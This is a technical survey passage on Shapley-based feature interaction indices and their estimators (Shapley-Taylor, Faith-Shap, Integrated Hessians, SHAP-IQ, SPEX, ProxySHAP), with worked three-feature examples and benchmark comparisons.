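As in the uniqueness proof, the Shapley value divides each Möbius coefficient equally among the features in its set, so φᵢ is the sum of a(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i.

There are 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients for n features, too many to report unless n is small. An interaction index therefore usually stops at groups of some maximum size, often two. This size is called the order of the explanation, and it is unrelated to the number of features someone must change to alter the predicted class. The coefficients of larger groups still affect the output, so each index needs a rule for distributing them among smaller groups. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that many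 published methods differ only in this rule.

### Why the Shapley axioms no longer settle the matter

The four Shapley axioms carry over to groups with little change. Symmetry and additivity (slightly strengthened to linearity) stay much the same, a group that contains a dummy feature scores 0, and the scores of all the groups must add up to v(N) − v(∅). But *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that these axioms determine a unique answer only when the order is one, meaning that each group is a single feature.

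The Shapley axioms no longer determine a unique set of scores when pairs of features are scored along with single features. For example, a model might output 1 only if three features are all present. Symmetry requires every single feature to have the same score s and every pair to have the same score p, and efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1. With single features only, 3s = 1, so s must be 1/3. With pairs included, 3s + 3p = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. The scores s = 0 and p = 1/3 satisfy the axioms, and so do s = −1/6 and p = 1/2. Each of the main proposals either adds a different axiom to choose between the solutions or gives up efficiency.

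### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index, which averages a group's discrete derivative over coalitions of the other features:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

Random orders give the same weights if we fuse the members of S into one artificial player, shuffle the players, and take the discrete derivative at the set T of players that come before the fused one. As with the Shapley value, every size of T has the same total weight.

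This index satisfies a recursive axiom instead of efficiency. The score of a pair must equal the Shapley value of one member when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. If x3 is always present, x2 has no effect and its Shapley value is 0. If x3 is always absent, the model is x1 AND x2, and x2 gets 1/2. The pair x2 and x3 therefore scores −1/2. This interpretation is useful to someone who already has Shapley values and wants to know how they depend on one another. Grabisch and Roubens extended the Banzhaf value in the same way.

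### Shapley-Taylor

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) restored efficiency and dropped the recursive axiom. It added an axiom, interaction distribution, for models that output a constant when every feature in some set is present and 0 otherwise. In such a model, a smaller group within the set must score 0 unless it has the maximum size the explanation allows. In a second-order explanation, where that maximum is two, a joint effect of three features must therefore go to the pairs rather than to single features.

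Groups below the maximum size k simply receive their Möbius coefficients. Groups of size k receive

$$I^k(S)=\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

This is the discrete derivative at the set of features that precede every member of S, averaged over all orders. For x2 and x3, that set is {1} in two of the six orders and empty in the other four, so the score is (2 × (−1) + 4 × 0)/6 = −1/3.

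The name comes from the Taylor series. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability q. The model's expected output is then a polynomial in q, which is 2q² − q³ in the example. A Taylor expansion around q = 0 gives exact terms up to order k − 1 and a remainder. Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that groups of fewer than k features correspond to the exact terms and groups of k features to the remainder.

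### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues extended a different property of the Shapley value, its role as the best additive approximation to the model. Faith-Shap looks for scores E(T), for groups of up to ℓ features, that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\ne N}w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell}E(T)\Big)^2$$

with KernelSHAP's weights w and an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions. They proved that no other index that comes from a regression of this type, with positive weights, satisfies all four extended axioms. PolySHAP fits the same polynomial to sampled coalitions.

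With every coalition available, the groups of the maximum size ℓ have a closed form:

$$E(S)=\frac{(2\ell-1)!}{((\ell-1)!)^2}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{(\ell+|T|-1)!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{(n+\ell-1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

For pairs in a three-feature model, both weights are 1/2, as in the Shapley interaction index. The pair scores therefore agree, although they generally differ when there are more features.

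These formulas give a comparison of the indices for pairs of features. Each index takes a pair's expected discrete derivative at each inclusion probability q and averages it over q with its own weighting. That weighting determines how the index divides the Möbius coefficient of a set of t ≥ 2 features. The row for the Shapley interaction index uses ordinary Shapley values as the single-feature scores.

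| Second-order index | Weight at inclusion probability q | Share for each pair | Share for each single feature | Total of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1/(t − 1) | 1/t | 1 + t/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − q) | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 6q(1 − q) | 6/(t(t + 1)) | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor puts the most weight on small coalitions, Faith-Shap puts the most on medium-sized ones, and the Shapley interaction index weights all sizes equally. For t = 2, every index gives the pair its full coefficient. Bordt and von Luxburg proved more generally that Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and a corrected form of the Shapley interaction index all return the Möbius coefficients if the model has no interactions above the chosen order. They state the result for two common choices of v, one of which requires independent features. The indices therefore differ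 only in how they handle higher-order effects, but these can be substantial. A random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income relied on interactions of very high order.

### The three-feature model and its negative score

The indices give the following scores for the three-feature model.

| Second-order index | x1 | x2 | x3 | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
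| Shapley interaction | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

All three give x1 a positive interaction with each of its partners, because it needs one of them to have any effect. All three also give x2 and x3 a negative interaction. The minus sign means that the two features are redundant, not that they do harm, since neither lowers the output of any coalition. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes the same pattern in models of decision-making, where a positive index goes with "and"-like behaviour, such as taking a minimum, and a negative one with "or"-like behaviour, such as taking a maximum.

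This reading of the sign holds when the features raise the output. If they lower it, redundancy appears as a positive score. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this in a random forest that predicts house prices. For houses priced below average, the features' separate effects were negative but most of the influential pairs had positive interactions, which suggests that the features substitute for each other. The analyst therefore has to compare an interaction's sign with the signs of the separate effects.

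Redundancy needs a negative coefficient only because every Möbius term is an AND. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, also allow OR terms, which take effect when at least one member of the group is present. The model x1 OR x2 has Möbius coefficients of 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and −1 for the pair, but it can be written as a single OR term with coefficient 1. They proved that the Shapley value also splits each OR term equally among the group's members. With both kinds of term, a model no longer has a unique decomposition, so their method searches for the one with the smallest total effect size.

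### What each side objects to

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index exaggerates joint effects. In their example, the model is x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3, and one would expect the three pairs to share c. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3, but the Shapley interaction index gives each c/2, or 3c/2 in total. If a model outputs 1 when all n features are present and 0 otherwise, the pair scores from the Shapley interaction index add up to n/2.

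One reply is that the single-feature scores can absorb the excess. Bordt and von Luxburg do this with n-Shapley Values, which correct the lower-order scores step by step so that the total always matches the output. At order two, each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. In the three-feature model this gives 1/6 to every feature, and the total falls from 3/2 to 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the same second-order correction and object that it can give single features the wrong sign. In their model the corrected score is 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6, even though each feature adds 1 by itself. (They print 1 − c/3, but with that figure the scores wouldn't add up to the output.)

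The other example from Dhamdhere and colleagues is a majority vote among three features, which outputs 1 when at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 because two features complement each other when the third is absent and are partly redundant when it is present. These opposite effects cancel in the average, as can also happen with single features. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it odd that a majority vote should have no pairwise interaction, and Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap also satisfies efficiency, but it gives every pair 0 and each single feature 1/3, so efficiency alone doesn't guarantee a nonzero pairwise interaction here.

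Tsai and colleagues call the recursive axiom less natural than the original axioms. They also object that the Shapley interaction index gives a pair the same score whatever the maximum order. This is useful in practice, however, because an analyst who adds triples to an explanation doesn't have to revise the pair scores.

The main criticism of Shapley-Taylor in the Faith-Shap paper is that scores below the maximum order depend only on very small coalitions. In the paper's example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and friction within each pair reduces the team's earnings by p. With p = 0.2, the whole team earns 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Nobody earns anything alone, so Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, and by efficiency and symmetry each pair also gets 0. Most teams of intermediate size earn a good deal, but the scores don't reflect this. Faith-Shap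 gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula for earnings. With p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor even gives pairs a positive score, although friction is the only interaction in teams of two or more.

Dhamdhere and colleagues defend their axiom on the grounds that it keeps the lower-order scores pure, so that a single feature's score never includes effects that need a partner. They acknowledge that the highest-order scores then mix several kinds of interaction, and that reducing the mixing requires a longer explanation. By this standard, Faith-Shap also has a problem. In the model that outputs 1 only when all three features are present, it gives each single feature −1/6, although no feature ever lowers the output. These negative scores make sense as coefficients of a fit, where they offset pair scores that would otherwise be too high, but it would be a mistake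 to read them as the effects of individual features.

Faith-Shap does better by its own criterion. In the original three-feature example, the sum of its scores differs from the true value by 1/6 for each of the six intermediate coalitions. Shapley-Taylor is exact for the three single features but off by 1/3 for each pair, so its total squared error is twice as large.

Zheng and colleagues criticise Faith-Shap for a different reason. If an analyst merges x2 and x3 into one feature, the model becomes a two-feature AND and the merged feature has a Shapley value of 1/2, while the separate values add up to only 1/3. They trace such conflicts to interactions that include some members of the group but not others, and they argue that it is better to accept the conflict than to try to remove it through regression, as Faith-Shap does. They describe the regression as pushing a group's value towards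 the sum of its members' scores, but this is true only of the first-order version, because pairs have scores of their own from order two onwards.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the choice of method should depend on the goal and context. Faith-Shap suits predicting the outputs of many coalitions from a short list of scores. Shapley-Taylor suits questions about what features do starting from an empty input, and the Shapley interaction index suits questions about how one feature's presence changes another's Shapley value. All three average over exponentially many coalitions, so an analyst with more than a few dozen features has to estimate them.

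### Methods that use gradients

If the model is differentiable, an analyst can avoid coalitions altogether. Integrated Gradients moves along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The result is itself a function of x. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore applied Integrated Gradients to its own output, to find how much feature j affects the importance of feature i. For two different features, this method, Integrated Hessians, gives

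$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x'+st(x-x'))}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt$$

A similar formula gives each feature's own score, Γᵢᵢ, and all the scores together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which makes them piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the formula would yield no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network. They found that fewer than 300 points along the path were generally enough for the scores to add up to approximately the output.

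On simulated data with known pairwise interactions, Integrated Hessians identified the important ones about as well as the two older Shapley indices, and was much faster. With 500 features and 1,000 inputs, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians also found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in a language model that correctly rated the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive. In a simpler network that rated the sentence negative, the method found mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "not".

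Integrated Hessians divides joint effects differently from the coalition indices. For the product x1x2 with a baseline of 0, it assigns 1/4 to each feature's own score and 1/4 to each of Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, so the pair gets only half of an effect that is entirely joint. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that a pure interaction should contribute nothing to single features. For the polynomial x1x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3, the method assigns 5/18 to each of {1,2} and {1,3} and −2/9 to {2,3}, summing both orders. The signs match those of the coalition indices, but the sizes are smaller because two thirds of the total goes to single features.

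Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, generalise the idea to any order. They treat attribution to feature i as an operator Aᵢ that turns one function into another, so that AᵢAⱼf is the Integrated Hessians score and AᵢAⱼAₖf is a third-order score. Summing the scores over the last feature gives the scores one order lower. To test the theory, they fitted a model to 500 noisy samples from a formula with known interactions, including 3x₁x₂x₃ and x₆x₇x₈. The second- and third-order scores recovered the formula's interaction structure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had already discussed extending Integrated Hessians to higher orders in 2023.

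Higher orders also reduce the leakage into single features. At order k, the product x1x2 has 2ᵏ scores of equal size, one for each sequence of k features drawn from the two. Only two of these sequences repeat one feature k times, so the pair's share rises from 1/2 at order two to 3/4 at order three and 7/8 at order four.

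## How coalitions are sampled to estimate interactions

A model with 100 features has 100 Shapley values, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Exact interaction scores, like exact Shapley values, depend on all 2ⁿ coalitions of the n features, but an estimator must produce many more of them from the same number of model calls. Its accuracy depends largely on how many scores it can update with each call.

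### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimator of the Shapley interaction index draws random orders in which the group moves as a single player, and averages its discrete derivatives. For the pair {1,2} in the three-feature model, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), the only other player is x3, so the coalition before the pair is empty half the time and {3} half the time. The two derivatives are

- at ∅: v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1,
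- at {3}: v({1,2,3}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({3}) = 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

The second is 0 because x3 already substitutes for x2. The mean is 1/2, the pair's exact score. Each draw takes four model calls.

A single random order of n features gives one draw for each pair of neighbours in it. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, count n − s + 1 usable groups of size s per order, each requiring 2ˢ model calls. With 100 features, an order therefore updates 99 of the 4,950 pairs and takes 396 calls. A hundred draws for every pair would take about 5,000 orders and two million calls, although storing the outputs that overlapping pairs share would roughly halve the number of calls. A hundred draws for every triple would take about 129 million calls, or 36 hours at a thousand calls a second. For single-feature scores alone, one order updates all 100 scores with 99 new calls.

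Shapley-Taylor scores have a similar problem. Each ordering of the features gives one sample for every pair, because the index uses the features that precede both members, wherever the two appear in the ordering. But each pair needs its own four calls, so one ordering takes 19,800 calls.

### Using each call for every group

SHAP-IQ removes this bottleneck by rewriting the index as a sum over coalitions instead of a sum over discrete derivatives. It works for any index that averages a group's discrete derivatives using weights m(t), where t is the size of the coalition the group joins. Every index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy has this form, including the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap.

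A coalition T appears in exactly one discrete derivative of a group S, the one at T∖S, which consists of the members of T outside S. Its sign there is positive if T lacks an even number of the members of S and negative if it lacks an odd number. The index is therefore

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S|-|T\cap S|}\,m(|T\setminus S|)\,v(T)$$

The outputs v(T) in this sum are the same for every group, and only their coefficients change. In the three-feature model, three coalitions have a nonzero output. The table gives their coefficients in the Shapley interaction index.

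| Coalition T | v(T) | Coefficient for {1,2} | Coefficient for {1,3} | Coefficient for {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| {1,3} | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum of coefficient × v(T) | | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

When there are too many features to evaluate every coalition, SHAP-IQ samples coalitions. For each group of features, it multiplies each sampled output by the group's coefficient, divides by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results. One model evaluation therefore updates all 4,950 pair scores for 100 features, and can also update the scores for triples. SHAP-IQ first subtracts the output for the empty coalition, v(∅), from every output, because otherwise the variance would grow with the square of v(∅). Like the SHAP library, it also evaluates every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes when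 the budget is large enough. For single features, it gives the same estimates as Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP, with a much simpler calculation.

The estimates are unbiased and converge to the exact index as the number of draws K grows. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error above ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of a single sampled term. The analyst can estimate σ² from the same draws.

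σ² can be very large. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the sampler picks every coalition size with equal probability, the variance for a group of s ≥ 2 features can grow in proportion to nˢ⁻¹. This happens because the sampler rarely draws some coalitions with large coefficients, such as the one that contains only the group itself. With 100 features, the coalition {i,j} has a coefficient of 1/99 in the score of the pair {i,j}, but the sampler draws it only once in about 500,000 draws. When it does, SHAP-IQ multiplies the output by 5,050 to compensate. For a triple, the factor is 166,650. Most samples miss these terms, and a sample that includes one gives it far too much weight. Evaluating all the coalitions that contain or lack exactly two features removes the worst terms for pairs and takes 9,900 calls, but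 the equivalent for triples requires 323,400.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on a sentiment classifier with 50 film reviews of 14 words each, on an image classifier with 50 images divided into 14 regions, and on synthetic functions of 30 features with 50 known interactions. The largest budget was 16,384 calls, the total number of coalitions for 14 features. For the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor, SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than sampling random orders. For Faith-Shap, a regression on sampled coalitions was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on the sentiment classifier but less accurate on the synthetic functions. In one comparison, the most accurate version used only the smallest and largest coalitions, with no random draws, which suggests that the draws added a lot of noise.

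### Averaging within strata

*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) extends Stratified SVARM from single features to groups. For a pair {i,j} and each number ℓ of other features, the method keeps four averages of the model's output, for coalitions that contain both i and j, only i, only j, or neither. Adding the first and last averages and subtracting the other two gives an estimate of the pair's mean discrete derivative at coalitions of ℓ other features. The unweighted average of these estimates over ℓ estimates the Shapley interaction index, and other indices use other weights.

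With 100 features, ℓ runs from 0 to 98, so each of the 4,950 pairs has 396 averages, nearly two million in total. Sampling separately for each average would be impractical, but every coalition belongs to exactly one average, or stratum, of every pair. In the three-feature model, the coalition {1,3} counts towards "only x1, with one other feature" for the pair {1,2}, "both, with no others" for {1,3} and "only x3, with one other feature" for {2,3}. One call therefore updates one average for every pair.

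The strata keep common and rare coalitions apart, so the method doesn't need to multiply an output by 5,050 to make up for a small chance of drawing it. Stratification helps most when the outputs within a stratum are similar, but each average gets only a small part of the sample. With 10,000 calls and 100 features, a pair's 396 averages receive a mean of about 25 outputs, and those for very small or very large coalitions receive far fewer. SVARM-IQ therefore uses SHAP-IQ's technique of evaluating all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased under mild assumptions and give bounds on the error.

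### Fitting a regression

An analyst can estimate Faith-Shap scores by fitting the regression that defines them to sampled coalitions, as KernelSHAP does for Shapley values. Fumagalli and four colleagues found a comparable regression for the Shapley interaction index in 2024, though they had thought a year earlier that one was unlikely to exist. Their paper, *KernelSHAP-IQ*, describes two versions. The simpler one fits all groups up to the maximum size in a single regression, but its scores don't converge to the index. The other solves a separate regression for each group size in turn to get scores that do.

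As with PolySHAP, a full fit needs at least as many model calls as coefficients. With 100 features, there are 4,950 coefficients for the pairs and 161,700 for the triples. Thies and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP-IQ is accurate but needs impractically many model calls for higher-order interactions, while SHAP-IQ is fast but inaccurate.

### Searching for a few large interactions

SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ keep a score for every group of features of the sizes they cover. For groups of up to five features out of 100, that would be about 79 million scores. *SPEX* (Kang et al., 2025) instead assumes that a few interactions account for most of the output and looks for those without listing the rest.

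SPEX writes the value function as a Fourier series over sets of features:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

The term for a set T is +F(T) if the coalition contains an even number of T's features and −F(T) if it contains an odd number. In the three-feature model, F is 3/8 for the empty set and −3/8 for {1}. It is −1/8 for {2}, {3} and {2,3}, and 1/8 for {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}. All eight coefficients are nonzero, whereas the Möbius form has only three terms. But if the model had 97 more features and ignored them, these eight would still be the only nonzero coefficients out of 2¹⁰⁰.

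Simple formulas convert the coefficients into the usual scores. The Shapley value of x1 is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over the sets T that contain x1 and have an odd number of members. In this example, the value is −2(−3/8 + 1/24) = 2/3, as before.

Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients over Möbius coefficients because they are less sensitive to noise. The Möbius coefficient of a five-feature set adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so errors of 0.01 in each could add up to 0.32. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1, so the same errors can change it by at most 0.01.

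To see how a sparse search can work, suppose only one coefficient F(T) is nonzero. Adding feature i to a coalition then reverses the sign of the output if i belongs to T and leaves it unchanged otherwise. With 100 features, T can be identified among all 2¹⁰⁰ sets with 101 calls, one for a starting coalition and one for each feature added to it.

If several coefficients are nonzero, their effects overlap, and the algorithm separates them through its choice of masks, the patterns of kept and replaced features. A sparse Fourier transform controls all the features with b switches, where b is small, and evaluates the model at all 2ᵇ settings. Adding and subtracting these outputs in different patterns gives 2ᵇ sums, each containing the coefficients of a different collection of feature sets. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify the feature set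 it belongs to, the algorithm repeats the evaluations with particular features reversed and checks which reversals change the sum's sign. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the remaining sums, which isolates others, and repeats the process.

SPEX adapts an algorithm of this kind that Li and colleagues published in 2014. Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm failed on every problem they considered, so they modified it heavily. They left the theoretical analysis of their version to future work, so SPEX lacks the guarantees of SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, and that it needs about 20,000 calls to find interactions of up to five features out of 100. That is far fewer than the 79 million possible scores, but still a lot of computation if every call runs a large language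 model.

### Using trees to find interactions

ProxySPEX reduces the number of calls by further assuming that when a set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large coefficients too. For example, if {1,2,3} has a large coefficient, then {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} probably do as well. To test this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its fit explained over 90% of the variance in the model's output. They then took the sets with the k largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each, and checked whether the resulting smaller sets were also among the k largest. On average, more than 80% of them were, for every k plotted. A stricter measure, which requires all of a set's subsets to be among the k largest, gave lower figures as k grew.

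The method first queries the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees fitted one after another, each to the errors left by the previous ones. The fitted trees serve as a proxy for the model, and their interactions are easy to compute. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because the algorithm builds them greedily. It splits on a feature that improves the fit by itself, then splits each branch on a feature that improves it further, so it finds the interaction {1,2} by first finding the effect of {1} or {2}.

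ProxySPEX calculates a tree's Fourier coefficients from the leaves upwards. At a split on feature i, it averages the two branches' coefficients to get the coefficients for sets without i, and takes half their difference to get the coefficients for sets with i. A tree with four leaves can represent the three-feature model exactly by splitting on x1, then x2, then x3. Applied to this tree, the procedure gives the eight coefficients above. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit them to the original outputs. In the sentiment and captioning tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

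Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and the LASSO, an additive regression that sets small coefficients to zero. They used budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 times n·log₂n calls, where n is the number of features. The table shows the largest budgets, calculated from the feature counts.

| Task | Features | Number of features | Model | Calls at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Words | 256–512 | DistilBERT | 16,384–36,864 |
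| HotpotQA (question answering) | Sentences | 64–128 | Llama | 3,072–7,168 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | Words | 256–512 | Llama | 16,384–36,864 |
| MS-COCO (images with captions) | Image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP | about 2,800–4,400 |

The main text and the appendix name different versions of Llama, so the size of the language model in these tests is unclear.

The measure of success was R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the explanation reproduces on 1,000 new masks. ProxySPEX improved on the LASSO by 15% to 25% on average, depending on the budget, which Butler and colleagues summarise as 20%. The LASSO stopped improving as the budget grew because an additive fit can't represent interactions. In the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for an equally good fit. It was only about three times as fast on sentiment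 and five times as fast on captioning, because fitting the trees also takes time.

These experiments don't compare ProxySPEX with SHAP-IQ or SVARM-IQ, since neither can list all the interactions at this scale. They measure how well a method predicts outputs, not how close its scores are to an exact index.

A second experiment tested whether the interactions helped identify influential features. For each method, Butler and colleagues looked for the r features whose removal would most change the fitted explanation's prediction, then removed those features from the real input. Finding them with the LASSO only requires ranking coefficients, while ProxySPEX requires a search over combinations of features, which an integer-programming solver can handle because there are few coefficients. Removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO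 chose. SPEX did better than the LASSO only on sentiment, because the budgets for the other three tasks were too small for SPEX.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to parts of a language model, using as features the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They took three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time, 96 heads in all, and measured accuracy on 120 history questions with each of 5,000 random subsets of heads switched on. This took about two and a half hours on one processor. On the remaining 111 questions, the heads selected by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those selected by the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the deeper layers.

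### When interactions are not sparse or hierarchical

Greedy trees can miss a large interaction entirely if no smaller subset of its features has an effect. Suppose a model outputs the exclusive or of x1 and x2. Over random masks, the average output is 1/2 whether x1 is present or absent, and the same is true of x2. Splitting on either feature alone therefore doesn't improve the fit, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either. With an exclusive or of five features, no split improves the fit until the tree has already split on four of them.

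Butler and colleagues tested this case with a synthetic function made of ten random five-feature Fourier terms and no smaller ones. The function is sparse, but the boosted trees fitted it poorly. SPEX assumes sparsity and doesn't need a hierarchy, so its assumption still holds. SPEX has difficulty when many coefficients are large, because most of its sums then contain several of them and the sign test can't identify a single set. Keeping only 200 coefficients would also discard much of the output.

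An analyst can check for these failures by comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs on new masks, but a good result is evidence mainly about masks like those tested. ProxySPEX draws every subset of features with equal probability, so a mask of a 400-word review keeps about 200 words and almost never fewer than 160 or more than 240. Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight, so about four fifths of the weight falls outside this range. A high R² on uniformly drawn masks is therefore only indirect evidence that Shapley values and their extensions are accurate. It is better evidence for Banzhaf values, which weight all coalitions equally.

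### Correcting the proxy with residuals

However accurately an analyst computes the interactions of a proxy, they are not the interactions of the model itself. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, can correct for the difference. It extends Regression MSR from single features to groups. If v̂ is the proxy, linearity gives

$$I_v(S)=I_{\hat v}(S)+I_{v-\hat v}(S)$$

ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly and estimates the second term, the residual, with the SHAP-IQ formula. Suppose the proxy for the three-feature model is x1x2 + x1x3, which misses the three-way term. The proxy's Shapley interaction scores are 1 for {1,2}, 1 for {1,3} and 0 for {2,3}. The residual is −x1x2x3, which contributes −1/2 to each pair. Adding this to the proxy's scores gives the correct scores of 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2.

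ProxySHAP computes the first term directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients. A coalition reaches a given leaf only if it contains every feature on one list and none on another, and such a rule has a closed-form score under each index. Adding these scores across the leaves gives the tree's score for a group of features in time proportional to the size of the tree. The Fourier calculation in ProxySPEX can grow as 4ᵈ with tree depth d, which is about a million at depth ten. Features that never occur together on a path from the root to a leaf have no interaction in that tree, so most groups score zero and ProxySHAP can skip them.

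The correction has the same weakness as SHAP-IQ, although the residuals are usually smaller than the outputs. Its variance is at most on the order of nᵏ⁻¹/m times the square of the largest residual, where n is the number of features, k the largest group size and m the number of sampled coalitions. With 100 features and 10,000 coalitions, nᵏ⁻¹/m is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for triples, so for triples the noise in the correction could be as large as the errors it is meant to fix. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. In their experiments, medium-sized problems met this second condition only above 10,000 coalitions. The variance bound assumes that the coalitions used for the correction are independent of the proxy, but ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to fit the proxy and compute the correction because this was more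 accurate in practice.

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs, usually explaining 30 inputs from each. They measured squared error against exact scores, which they computed from all coalitions for up to 25 features and from the model's structure for larger problems. ProxySHAP had lower errors, often by several orders of magnitude, than ProxySPEX, the best earlier method at small budgets, and KernelSHAP-IQ, the best at large ones. The correction made the estimates worse on Splice, one of the larger problems, but improved them on Mutagenicity, a graph dataset, once the budget was large enough. A linear proxy with interaction terms sometimes beat the trees, but it becomes impractical with many features.

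Many of the tabular tasks involve explaining boosted trees, which favours a proxy made of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks and synthetic functions. For CLIP, where no exact scores were available, they used 200 images with captions, 60 to 72 features per pair and 1,000 to 100,000 calls. Uncorrected ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and the original regression method, judged by how the output changed when they inserted or deleted features in order of importance. The correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the result.

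### Testing interactions against known grammars

An estimator can closely approximate an exact interaction index that doesn't reflect the rule the model has learned. To test for this, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small neural networks on artificial languages with known rules. The networks had to tell valid strings from strings with one altered symbol, and they reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. They had presumably learned the rules, so a good interaction method should give its highest scores to the symbols that the rules connect.

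In the first language, a string was valid if its first two symbols were the same. The second consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket should interact with its partner. Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with its parent in a syntactic parse. Limiting the sentences to 14 tokens let them compute the Shapley-based indices exactly, so sampling error can't explain those results.

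The scores below show how highly each method ranked the correct partner among all the other symbols or words. A score of 1 means the correct partner always came first, and random rankings score about 0.5. The column headings give the replacement values.

| Method | First two symbols: zeros | First two symbols: valid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | English: zeros | English: padding token |
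|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both features | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
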